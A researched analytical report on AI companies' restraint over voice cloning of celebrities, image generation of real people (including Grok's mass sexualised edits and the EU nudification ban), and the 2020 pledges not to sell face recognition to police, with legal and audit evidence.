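Johansson's position resembled Midler's in some ways. Johansson's voice is widely known, and OpenAI was promoting a product and had asked her to take part. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told The Washington Post that OpenAI would have to explain Altman's post and why he contacted Johansson again just before the launch.

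Johansson would have had a harder time than Midler proving deliberate imitation. After Midler refused, Young & Rubicam hired Hedwig and told her to copy Midler, whereas OpenAI recorded its actor before it approached Johansson. Nobody has produced an instruction from OpenAI to imitate anyone. The 1988 ruling also concerned singers, and Johansson is known mainly as an actor, though a court might well have extended it to her.

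OpenAI had reason to withdraw the Sky voice even if it did not expect to lose in court. A lawsuit could have exposed its internal messages about the voice, and ChatGPT still had four other voices without Sky. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do if a celebrity objected to something more valuable.

The Tennessee General Assembly went further with its *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024*, known as the ELVIS Act. It gives every individual, famous or not, a property right in their voice, including a simulation that listeners can readily identify as theirs. *The ELVIS Act*, an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, suggests that the law also covers human sound-alikes.

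The Act lets people sue anyone who publishes a copy of their voice knowing it was unauthorised. They can also sue a software supplier if the software's "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable person's voice and the supplier knows that the person did not agree. An app built to sound like one famous singer would fit that description. A general voice cloning service could argue that its main purpose is not to copy anyone in particular.

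The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the federal NO FAKES Act in June 2026. The bill would give every individual a national right to control digital replicas of their voice and appearance, and would make people and companies liable for producing or distributing unauthorised ones (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). It would also require online platforms to remove unlicensed deepfakes (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026).

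The bill has critics outside the AI industry. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms. The censorship worry is reasonable, because a platform will probably take down a parody if leaving it up is riskier.

On 30 September 2026, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, single-handedly blocked the bill, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill has not become law, so protection still depends heavily on which state's law applies.

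| | Who can sue | Whom they can sue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Midler v. Ford* | Professional singers with distinctive, widely known voices | Sellers who deliberately imitate them to sell a product | Precedent on California law since 1988 |
| ELVIS Act | Every individual | Knowing users and publishers, and some toolmakers | In force in Tennessee since 1 July 2024 |
| NO FAKES Act | Every individual | Producers and distributors of unauthorised replicas | Stalled in the Senate |

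### Paying for the voice instead

Meta chose to pay for permission to use celebrities' voices. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) published a Bloomberg report that the company was offering Hollywood actors millions of dollars for the right to record and use their voices. In September, Meta added the voices of Awkwafina, Kristen Bell, John Cena, Judi Dench and Keegan-Michael Key to its chatbot (CNN, 2024). The Wall Street Journal reported that the price was "millions of dollars" for each actor, according to Slashdot's *Meta's AI Can Now Talk To You In the Voices of Awkwafina*.

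It is unclear whether the voices were worth the money. Meta's earlier chatbots with the faces of celebrities such as Kendall Jenner and Tom Brady did not catch on, Notopoulos noted in *Meta has a curious addiction to celebrities*. If a famous voice attracts few extra users, a company loses little by not copying it.

ElevenLabs also bought licences. In July 2024 it announced agreements with the estates of Judy Garland, James Dean, Burt Reynolds and Laurence Olivier that let its reading app narrate text in the actors' voices. In November 2025 it opened a marketplace where companies can ask to license famous voices, and announced deals with Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey.

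The American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, negotiated terms for performers who could not get such deals on their own. Its January 2024 agreement with Replica Studios, a voice technology company, set conditions for consent and pay when video game makers use digital copies of members' voices. That August, the union reached an agreement with Narrativ, an online marketplace, that lets members set the price for using their cloned voices in audio advertisements.

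Licensing also makes unauthorised copying riskier. The court in *Midler* valued the singer's voice at the market rate for her to perform in person, and a celebrity's lawyer can cite Meta's licensing deals as evidence of a recent price.

### Copies made by users

Less than a year after Meta launched its licensed voices, Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* (2025) found dozens of flirtatious chatbots on Meta's apps that used the names and likenesses of stars, including Swift, Anne Hathaway, Selena Gomez and Johansson. Users had made many of them with Meta's chatbot-building tool, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two "parody" versions of Swift.

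The Annapurna Express, summarising the investigation, reported that three of the bots had more than 10 million interactions before Meta removed them. Some bots impersonated minors, including a 16-year-old actor, and produced inappropriate images when prompted. Global Village Space, also summarising the investigation, reported that the bots often insisted they were the real celebrities. Meta acknowledged that the bots broke its rules, blamed poor enforcement and deleted about a dozen.

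This case concerned names and images more than voices, but the same legal right covers all three. Meta had a rule against the conduct but did not enforce it well. The employee's bots are harder to excuse as a moderation problem, since Meta could control what its own staff published more easily than what millions of users published.

OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, which also produces speech, had stricter rules for living people than for historical figures. When OpenAI launched it with a social app on 30 September 2025, users who wanted to appear in videos recorded themselves first and then chose who else could use their likeness. OpenAI did not apply this opt-in rule to historical figures, and users soon made videos of dead celebrities. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, publicly asked people to stop sending her videos of her father.

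On 16 October, OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request and said that representatives of other historical figures could also ask for those figures to be excluded. Its safeguards for living people had also failed at times. The actor Bryan Cranston found that Sora could generate his voice and likeness even though he had not opted in. In a joint statement with Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and Hollywood talent agencies on 20 October, OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, so the stronger safeguards were tested only briefly.

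ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had a similar experience with its video model Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. A realistic clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt spread widely online. The model could also generate a plausible copy of a person's voice from a photo of their face, and ByteDance suspended that feature after a Chinese video maker showed that it had reproduced his voice. SAG-AFTRA and the Hollywood studios protested, and Disney sent a legal demand. ByteDance promised stronger safeguards against unauthorised use of people's likenesses and intellectual property. Much of the studios' complaint concerned copyrighted characters, so it is unclear how much the actors' own rights influenced ByteDance.

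### Is fear of lawsuits the explanation?

The ability to sue does not by itself prevent copying. Few possible plaintiffs are as rich, recognisable and well advised as Swift, yet Meta's users and at least one employee copied her. Johansson got OpenAI to drop its Sky voice, but Meta's apps hosted a chatbot of her the following year.

The expected legal and reputational cost (L in the earlier two-firm example) is probably high for an official celebrity voice and lower for a tool that lets users create one. A company that gives its assistant a star's voice makes a highly visible decision, leaves a record of it and cannot blame a customer. When users make the copies, the celebrity has to find them, and the company can say that users broke its rules.

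OpenAI's first rules for Sora, which distinguished between living and dead people, also fit this explanation. A video of a dead performer can distress the family as much as a video of a living performer distresses that performer, but legal protection after death varies by state. In Tennessee, for example, the exclusive right lasts ten years after death and can then end after two years without commercial use. OpenAI may also have made this distinction because historical figures are common subjects of satire and education.

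Publicity may matter as much as the law. Johansson, Cranston and the King estate all got changes from OpenAI without winning a lawsuit, and each could attract worldwide press coverage. The people best able to sue are usually also the best able to attract coverage, so these cases don't show how much of OpenAI's response was due to legal risk and how much to publicity. AI companies that hope to sell to film studios also have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with actors.

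Whatever the reason, only individual firms are holding back. Anyone can still use Speechify or a surviving copy of VibeVoice to clone a celebrity's voice as easily as any other.

### What protection ordinary people have

*Midler* does not protect people whose voices are not widely known. The ELVIS Act covers them in principle, but they have to discover the copy, identify who made it and pay for a lawsuit. Their damages may be small, because an unknown voice has little market value. The Act also lets a record company sue on behalf of an artist under an exclusive contract, but most people have no company with a financial reason to defend their voice. OpenAI's ban on asking for a named person's voice likewise gives little protection to someone whose name the model would not recognise.

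Little-known voice actors have had some success in court. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage recorded samples for clients they met on the freelance site Fiverr. They say the clients promised to use the recordings only for limited purposes such as research. Lehrman later happened to hear a clone of his voice on a podcast, and the two sued Lovo, one of the companies in the Consumer Reports test, alleging that it had sold clones of their voices under other names. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, but let claims under the state's civil rights and consumer protection laws proceed.

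Union agreements help only the performers and companies they cover, and OpenAI's casting flier for ChatGPT had asked for nonunion actors. The actor behind Sky agreed to the work, and OpenAI says it paid all five actors above top-of-market rates. But OpenAI promised those payments only while its products used their voices, so when it withdrew Sky, she stood to lose income because her voice reminded people of someone more famous. In a statement through her agent, she said the backlash sometimes felt personal because "it’s just my natural voice".

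## What happened to limits on AI images of real people?

The large developers were much stricter about images of real people in 2022 than they are now. OpenAI at first refused to edit photos of faces, and Google released no image generator. Over the next three years, both companies dropped most of those limits but kept their rules against sexual images of real people. xAI's chatbot Grok produced such images on an enormous scale around January 2026, and its main rivals did not do the same.

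### Faces, Imagen and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, which generates and edits images from written instructions, in April 2022 and gave access only to a small group of testers. To prevent deepfakes, the company later began rejecting uploads that contained realistic faces and attempts to imitate celebrities or politicians, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* (2022). Google announced Imagen that May but did not release it, citing the risk of misuse and the social biases the model had learned from images scraped from the web.

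Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022. Anyone with a good graphics card could then run the model at home and switch off its safety filter with a small change to the code. That same month, Google researchers described DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image model what a particular subject looks like from a handful of photos. They did not release their code, but outside programmers adapted the method to Stable Diffusion within weeks. After that, people could get realistic pictures of a chosen person even if OpenAI and Google declined to supply them.

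On 19 September, four weeks after Stability AI's release, OpenAI emailed DALL-E users that they could upload and edit photos with faces. In the email, reproduced in Nono.MA's *Editing photos with faces on DALL·E is back* (2022), OpenAI said that users missed trying out hairstyles and changing the backgrounds of family photos. It also mentioned a reconstructive surgeon who used DALL-E to help patients picture their results. OpenAI attributed the change to improvements in its safety system. The terms of service still banned uploading images of people without their consent, ForkLog noted, though OpenAI had no obvious way to check. OpenAI removed DALL-E's waiting list on 28 September.

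The main changes at the two companies ran as follows:

| Date | What changed | What the company cited |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | OpenAI allows edits to photos of faces and opens DALL-E 2 to everyone | User demand and better detection of misuse |
| November 2022 | Google announces a narrow Imagen demonstration in a test app | The need for early feedback |
| February 2024 | Google adds image generation to its chatbot Bard | Filters against sexual or violent images and named people |
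| August 2024 | Google restores images of people, which it had paused in February over inaccurate historical scenes, but still excludes identifiable individuals | Technical improvements and more testing |
| March 2025 | OpenAI lets ChatGPT depict adult public figures | A preference for narrower rules over blanket refusals |
| August 2025 | Google upgrades Gemini's photo editor so that people keep their likeness from one edit to the next | Small flaws matter when people edit pictures of themselves or people they know |

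### Competition or better safeguards?

OpenAI loosened its limits four weeks after Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights in August 2022. The release probably led OpenAI to move faster in a direction it had already chosen, since it had started inviting a million people from its waiting list in July. OpenAI also faced competition in July, when the image generator Midjourney opened to the public.

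OpenAI's explanation, that its safeguards had improved, is plausible but hard to check, because the company did not publish how often its filters missed a harmful edit. The order in which it relaxed its limits gives the explanation some support. In 2022 OpenAI allowed face edits such as new hairstyles but kept its bans on sexual and violent images, and it allowed images of politicians only much later. A filter can recognise nudity whoever the person is, but it can't easily recognise deception, because a fake photo of a politician accepting an envelope looks much like a real one. A company that trusted its nudity filter would therefore have had reason to allow face edits first. However, a company trying to attract customers might also have started with hairstyles, since that is what most people wanted.

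Competition alone explains Google's record less well. Google faced the same freely available rival from August 2022 but took about a year and a half to add image generation to its chatbot. Competition seems to have affected when the companies loosened their rules more than which rules they loosened, though neither has said that a rival's release influenced it.

### OpenAI stops refusing public figures

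DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023, declined requests for a public figure by name. On 25 March 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator built into GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), the model could often depict a public figure from a text prompt alone. The company said it would not block images of adult public figures but would apply the safeguards it already used for edits to uploaded photos of people. These were meant to block realistic images of underage public figures, along with erotic, hateful and violent material that broke its policies. The software developer Simon Willison called the policy much more permissive than the one for DALL-E.

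OpenAI's Joanne Jang argued that AI company employees should not decide what other people may create, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*. She wanted to replace blanket refusals in sensitive areas with rules aimed at real-world harm. A ban on images of public figures blocks satire and news illustration as well as smears. It also requires someone to decide who counts as a public figure. OpenAI avoided that decision with an opt-out list, which Jang said was open to anyone its models could depict, BGR reported.

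Jang's argument has merit because a ban on sexual images, unlike a ban on famous names, protects a private person whose classmate uploads her photo as much as it protects a film star.

The opt-out is the weaker part of the policy. People have to learn that the list exists and ask to join it, possibly after they have been harmed, and joining affects only OpenAI's products. Six months later, OpenAI used an opt-in rule for living people in Sora 2, so such a rule was evidently workable in at least one product.

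The Decoder suggested that rivals with looser rules, such as xAI, may have put pressure on OpenAI. The timing is consistent with this, because Grok began making pictures of politicians and celebrities in August 2024, before OpenAI changed its policy. But the gap was seven months, and Jang's stated reasons don't depend on what competitors offered. The evidence that competition played a role is weaker here than in 2022.

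### Grok's sexualised edits

xAI treated permissiveness as a selling point. The image and video generator it launched in August 2025 had a "spicy" setting for sexual content. In late December, xAI rolled out picture editing for Grok on the social network X, which it owned, as Seck and Maier describe in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (2026). A user could reply to a stranger's photo, ask Grok's public account to alter it, and have the result appear in public under the original post.

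On 31 December, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Many users then asked Grok to undress women and children in real photos. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

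Two groups estimated how many were sexual:

- The New York Times, where Conger and colleagues work, ran 525,000 of the images through one AI model that looked for women and another that judged whether the picture was sexual. Reporters then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, sexualised women.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period. It classed 12,995 as sexualised and 101 as probably showing children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to 4.6 million images, that gives about 3 million sexualised images and 23,338 of children.

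The estimate for children is based on only 101 pictures. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and classifier mistakes could shift the estimate further. The Center also counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and neither group established how many people had objected to their picture or, like Musk, had made it themselves. The number of non-consensual edits is therefore lower than 3 million, by an unknown amount, but still very large by earlier standards. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the biggest forums for faked sexual content, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

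Governments quickly announced responses. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January. The European Commission opened an inquiry on 26 January into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's features, as it explained in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

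On 8 January, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images but still let those users create abusive ones. On 14 January, it said that nobody could use the account to put real people in bikinis or similarly revealing clothes. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X* attributes the change in policy to pressure from European regulators. That explanation seems right, because X had kept the feature running through a week of public complaints.

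### Did the restrictions work?

The limits worked partly, and mainly where the public could see. Conger and colleagues found that after the second step, Grok's account largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. X had not extended the restrictions to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

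Reuters reporters tested Grok later in January with photos of themselves and one another, often telling it that the person in the picture had not consented. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. The test was small and involved only a few journalists, but the safeguards failed more than half the time, which is too often to consider them working.

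In June, an investigation found that Grok's platform still hosted sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). This shows that existing images had not been removed, but it does not by itself prove that Grok was still making new ones. In July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026). If she wins, xAI will be legally required to keep a promise that it can currently withdraw.

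Regulators have moved more slowly since January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows the case still open in mid-October, with no finding. Ofcom has narrowed it to illegal content after X fixed a separate problem with age checks on pornography. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for generating illegal images, because the Online Safety Act does not cover that kind of generation. X's own restrictions had much the same gap.

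### Rivals did not copy Grok

The Reuters reporters also tried near-identical prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused. WIRED had reported in December 2025, however, that simple instructions could get ChatGPT and Gemini to turn photos of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis. OpenAI and Google both prohibited such edits, and neither relaxed its rule in response to Grok's surge.

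OpenAI and Google had some commercial reason to offer the same feature. X's head of product said on 6 January that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, although he did not mention the images. But the legal and reputational harm they risked, L in the two-firm example, was probably large enough that they preferred to withhold the feature whatever xAI did. Both sell to businesses and schools. The investigations of X would also have raised their estimate of L, so Grok's example may have made them more cautious.

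In this case, other firms mostly did not follow the least careful firm, despite the common claim that it sets the standard for everyone. The claim may be more accurate for pictures of public figures, where OpenAI did move towards xAI's position, the harm is more disputed and the legal risk is lower.

The claim is much more accurate as a description of what people can obtain. Dedicated "nudify" websites, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude, operated before Grok's surge and still do, and restraint by OpenAI or Google would not have closed them. The ten most popular drew over 38 million visits in October 2026, including more than six million from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026).

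Grok's surge is nevertheless good evidence that restraint by a large platform matters. Tools for undressing strangers in images were already easy to buy, yet output from Grok's account rose 14-fold once people could request such images by replying to a post on a major social network and the network's owner had advertised the feature. Experts told Conger and colleagues that Grok differed from earlier tools because its images were public and so numerous. If ChatGPT and Gemini had offered the same feature, there would presumably have been many more victims.

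### Laws against undressing tools

The EU banned these tools on 2 December 2026. The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 had no such ban, but the EU's member governments and the European Parliament each added one in 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Grok's surge came between the proposal and these additions, and very likely explains the change.

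The EU AI Act's new rule covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A supplier may sell an image generator only if the generator has adequate technical safeguards against such uses (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). An organisation that uses somebody else's system breaks the rule only if it uses the system to make such material (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

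On a plain reading, many of Grok's bikini pictures would fall outside this ban, because a bikini covers the intimate parts. The Commission is taking comments until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines that may settle the question.

The EU's ban on AI nudifiers had little visible effect at first. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that Alexios Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudify sites from at least two EU countries. When they uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman, eight of the ten sites removed clothing and six undressed her completely for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026). The only safeguard they found was a checkbox confirming consent, the same check that several voice cloning companies relied on. One site, under Estonian law, appeared to have closed. A test in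 the first days of a law can't show how well authorities will enforce it, but this one does show that the threat of enforcement didn't persuade most operators to leave the EU in advance.

Enforcement may work better against the companies that lead users to the tools. According to its press release *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudify apps from spreading on their services, and it describes app stores as often the main route to these apps. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, found no apps in Apple's or Google's stores that were specifically aimed at making nudes, but it found that Google's search engine led straight to lists of nudify websites. Both accounts may be right, since developers can advertise a nudify app as an ordinary photo editor.

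American and British rules focus on removing the images. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that both countries now require platforms to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. In September, Ofcom (2026) told platforms they had weeks to introduce measures against the spread of intimate deepfakes. Removal helps only after someone has made and posted the image, and usually after the victim has found it. The British government also plans to ban the tools used to make such images by the end of 2026.

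Open-weight models are the hardest for any of these laws to reach. A ban can remove a named app while the underlying model stays online for other developers to use. Hugging Face forbids non-consensual sexual images, but the research group AI Forensics found that only 3% of the small hosted apps it audited there moderated their own output, The Next Web reported. Shultz and colleagues want the EU rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models too.

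## What became of the 2020 promises not to sell face recognition to police?

Over four days in June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced limits on selling face recognition. Amazon and Microsoft still keep the core of their promises, but IBM later took on a British contract that includes face matching for police. American police kept using the technology because the specialist companies that were already its main suppliers continued to sell it.

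Police mainly want face identification, searching for one face among many stored faces to learn whose it is. A detective typically starts with a still from a security camera. The software turns the face into a string of numbers, compares it with the strings for faces in a database, and returns the most similar faces with a score for each. Someone has to choose a threshold, the lowest score that counts as a match. Lowering the threshold finds more true matches but also more false ones.

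### The tests that came before the promises

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ that predicts a person's gender from a photo. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They chose these countries for their high share of women in parliament and their range of skin colours. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers compared the three lighter types with the three darker ones.

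| Share of wrong guesses | Everyone | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% |

Some of the African portraits were of lower quality, which might have explained the gap, so the researchers looked separately at South Africa, where the photos were good and skin types varied most. They found the same pattern. Official portraits are also easy to analyze, so the error rates would probably be higher for ordinary photos.

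*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies from the first audit had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft's had fallen to 1.5%. Amazon's Rekognition, which the first audit had not covered, had an error rate of 31.37% for the same group. Public criticism seems to have pushed the three named companies to improve, although nobody had measured Amazon's earlier performance for comparison.

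Matt Wood of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, objected strongly to the research in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He argued that guessing gender and matching faces are different functions that use different technology, and that the researchers had used an outdated version of Rekognition and had not stated their confidence threshold. Amazon's own test of more than 12,000 images found no significant difference between ethnic groups in how accurately Rekognition guessed gender. In another test, Amazon compared parliamentary portraits with a million other faces and got no false matches at a 99% confidence threshold.

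Wood was right that the audit did not measure face identification, and the think tank ITIF's *Note to Press* (2019) criticised journalists for missing the distinction. But Amazon's figure of zero covers only false matches. Wood did not report how many true matches the software missed, and a strict threshold usually makes it miss more of them.

Better evidence came in December 2019, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of face matching itself, covering 189 algorithms. When comparing two photos, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. The gap varied widely, and some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a database showed little difference between groups. Amazon had not submitted Rekognition for testing.

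Snow (2018), in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, describes a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) loaded 25,000 public arrest photos into Rekognition and searched them for every member of Congress, using Amazon's default settings. The test cost $12.33. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members. Eleven of the 28, or 39%, were people of colour, compared with about 20% of Congress. If race made no difference to the errors, a share that high would occur by chance only one or two times in a hundred.

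Amazon replied that its default threshold of 80% suited general uses but that police should use 99%, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). The test therefore doesn't show much about how a careful police force would fare, but not every force was careful. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* pointed to a 2017 guide that Amazon wrote with the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which set the threshold at 85%. On the day Amazon's blog recommended 99%, a company spokesperson recommended at least 95%, according to a timeline by the watchdog group POGO. The sheriff's office later told Gizmodo that it didn't use a threshold at all.

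### What each company promised

The promises came two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, while protests against police racism were spreading across the country.

| | What the company would withhold | From whom | For how long | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 8 June | "General purpose" face recognition and analysis software | All customers | No end date | Holds a British contract that includes face matching for police |
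| Amazon, 10 June | Rekognition's face recognition | Police | One year | No end date, but narrower wording |
| Microsoft, 11 June | Face recognition software | US police departments | Until a national law "grounded in human rights" | Still in force |

IBM's promise sounded the broadest, but it applied to "general purpose" face recognition, which left room for systems that IBM built for a particular customer. Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020) reported that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, had told Congress that the company opposed using the technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling. IBM also said it would stop developing and researching the technology, according to Peters' *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology* (2020).

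Amazon hoped its one-year moratorium would give Congress time to pass suitable rules. It let three organisations, including the anti-trafficking group Thorn, keep using Rekognition to rescue trafficking victims and find missing children. Amazon did not specify in its two-paragraph announcement whether "police" included federal agencies, and it did not answer when reporters asked, according to an Associated Press story in Courthouse News.

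Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company was not supplying face recognition to any US police department at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). Smith did not mention federal agencies in his promise. Days later, the ACLU released emails showing that Microsoft had tried to sell face recognition to the federal Drug Enforcement Administration, starting in 2017.

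Amazon probably gave up the most at the time, because it had at least one police customer to lose. Microsoft gave up only future sales, and IBM was leaving a business that reportedly brought in little money. Smith wanted Congress to act. Prothom Alo's *Microsoft won’t sell facial recognition tech to police* reported him saying that if all the responsible companies left the market to less scrupulous ones, the people they meant to protect might be no better off.

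### Amazon's moratorium lasts but narrows

Amazon's one-year moratorium was due to end on 10 June 2021. Three weeks earlier, the company extended it "until further notice" and declined to explain why. The ACLU (2021) welcomed the extension but called on governments to end police use of face recognition from any vendor. The activist Evan Greer pointed out that Amazon could resume sales whenever it liked (Common Dreams, 2021). Amazon has not resumed sales in the five years since, at least not to American police departments.

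Amazon has since described the moratorium more narrowly. In 2020, it covered "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology". In 2022, Amazon told shareholders that it covered only police departments' use of the face comparison feature in criminal investigations. The current AWS service terms, updated in May 2026, keep that wording and exempt searches for missing people.

The same terms set rules for "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations. For example, a trained person must examine the evidence before anyone acts on a match, and the agency must tell the public how it uses the system. These rules would serve little purpose if the moratorium covered every such agency, so Amazon seems to bar police departments but let other investigators, such as the FBI, use face comparison. The terms link to an FBI statement as a model of public disclosure.

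In January 2024, FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the FBI was in the "initiation" phase of using Rekognition. The FBI called the work Project Tyr, according to Computer Weekly. Rekognition can also find objects such as weapons in pictures, and neither Amazon nor the Justice Department would tell FedScoop whether the FBI had access to face recognition, so the project doesn't prove that Amazon broke its promise. But it shows that Amazon was willing to work with the FBI on a product that many people thought it had withdrawn from policing.

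Charles Forrest, a former AWS account manager, has made a more serious accusation. According to documents from his British employment case over his dismissal, UK police ran Rekognition against millions of arrest photos and used it with body cameras. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* reports that Amazon denied breaching its moratorium. Biometric Update had not verified the documents, and Forrest had a stake in the claim, which remains unproven. Biometric Update's *Amazon firm* adds that the Financial Times had reported British police using Rekognition after the moratorium began, and that Amazon had never publicly promised to close existing police accounts.

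### IBM builds a face matcher for the Home Office

IBM was working with British police again within about two months. Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database* describes a contract for an interface that would let officers search police records, including by face. IBM supplied the platform, while the matching algorithm came with the existing police database.

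The Home Office (2023), the British ministry for policing and immigration, then gave IBM a larger contract, running from June 2023 to June 2028, to build a platform for matching fingerprints and faces. Wilding reports in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that the contract was worth £54.7 million. The plan started with fingerprint matching, followed by face matching for immigration and then for law enforcement. The platform compares a photo with a stored database, so it performs face identification.

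IBM told Wilding that the software was not general-purpose and could not take in video, which picking faces out of a crowd would normally require. That is a reasonable defence of the letter's exact words, but it fits badly with IBM's statement that it would stop developing the technology, and with its September 2020 description of this kind of one-to-many matching as the type most likely to serve mass surveillance and racial profiling. TechSpot found that Krishna's letter had disappeared from IBM's website by then, apparently in early 2022.

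IBM therefore kept its promise in name only. A buyer who needs a national police system wants one built to order anyway, so a seller loses little by promising not to sell a general-purpose product.

### Microsoft adds limits and keeps its condition

In June 2022, Microsoft announced that all customers would need approval to use its face recognition service. New customers had to apply and describe their intended use, and existing customers had a year to get approval. Basic face detection, which finds a face in a picture without identifying it, stayed open to everyone.

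Microsoft also retired tools that claimed to infer a person's emotional state, gender, age, smile, hair or makeup. It said it dropped emotion inference because of privacy concerns, the lack of an agreed definition of "emotions", and the difficulty of reading feelings from expressions across cultures and situations. It made an exception for accessibility products such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. The retired tools included the gender classifier from the 2018 audit, even though Microsoft had by then cut its error rate on darker-skinned women to 1.5%.

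Microsoft now requires customers who create a new face recognition account to agree that it won't be used by or for a US police department, according to its documentation. In May 2024 the company added a similar ban to the rules for Azure OpenAI, the service through which it sells OpenAI's models to businesses. The new rules also barred police anywhere in the world from using the service for real-time face recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled settings, Quartz reported.

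The previous rules had already barred all users from identifying people by their faces, as Biometric Update noted, though headlines presented this as a new restriction. Naming American police made the ban more explicit for them and may have loosened it for other customers.

A later Microsoft code of conduct bans face recognition by or for "state or local" police in the United States. Like Amazon's wording, this leaves out federal agencies. But the code keeps the worldwide rule on mobile cameras and separately forbids identifying people in real time without their valid consent, so Microsoft's limits still cover some federal uses. On a plain reading, these include immigration officers scanning faces in the street with their phones.

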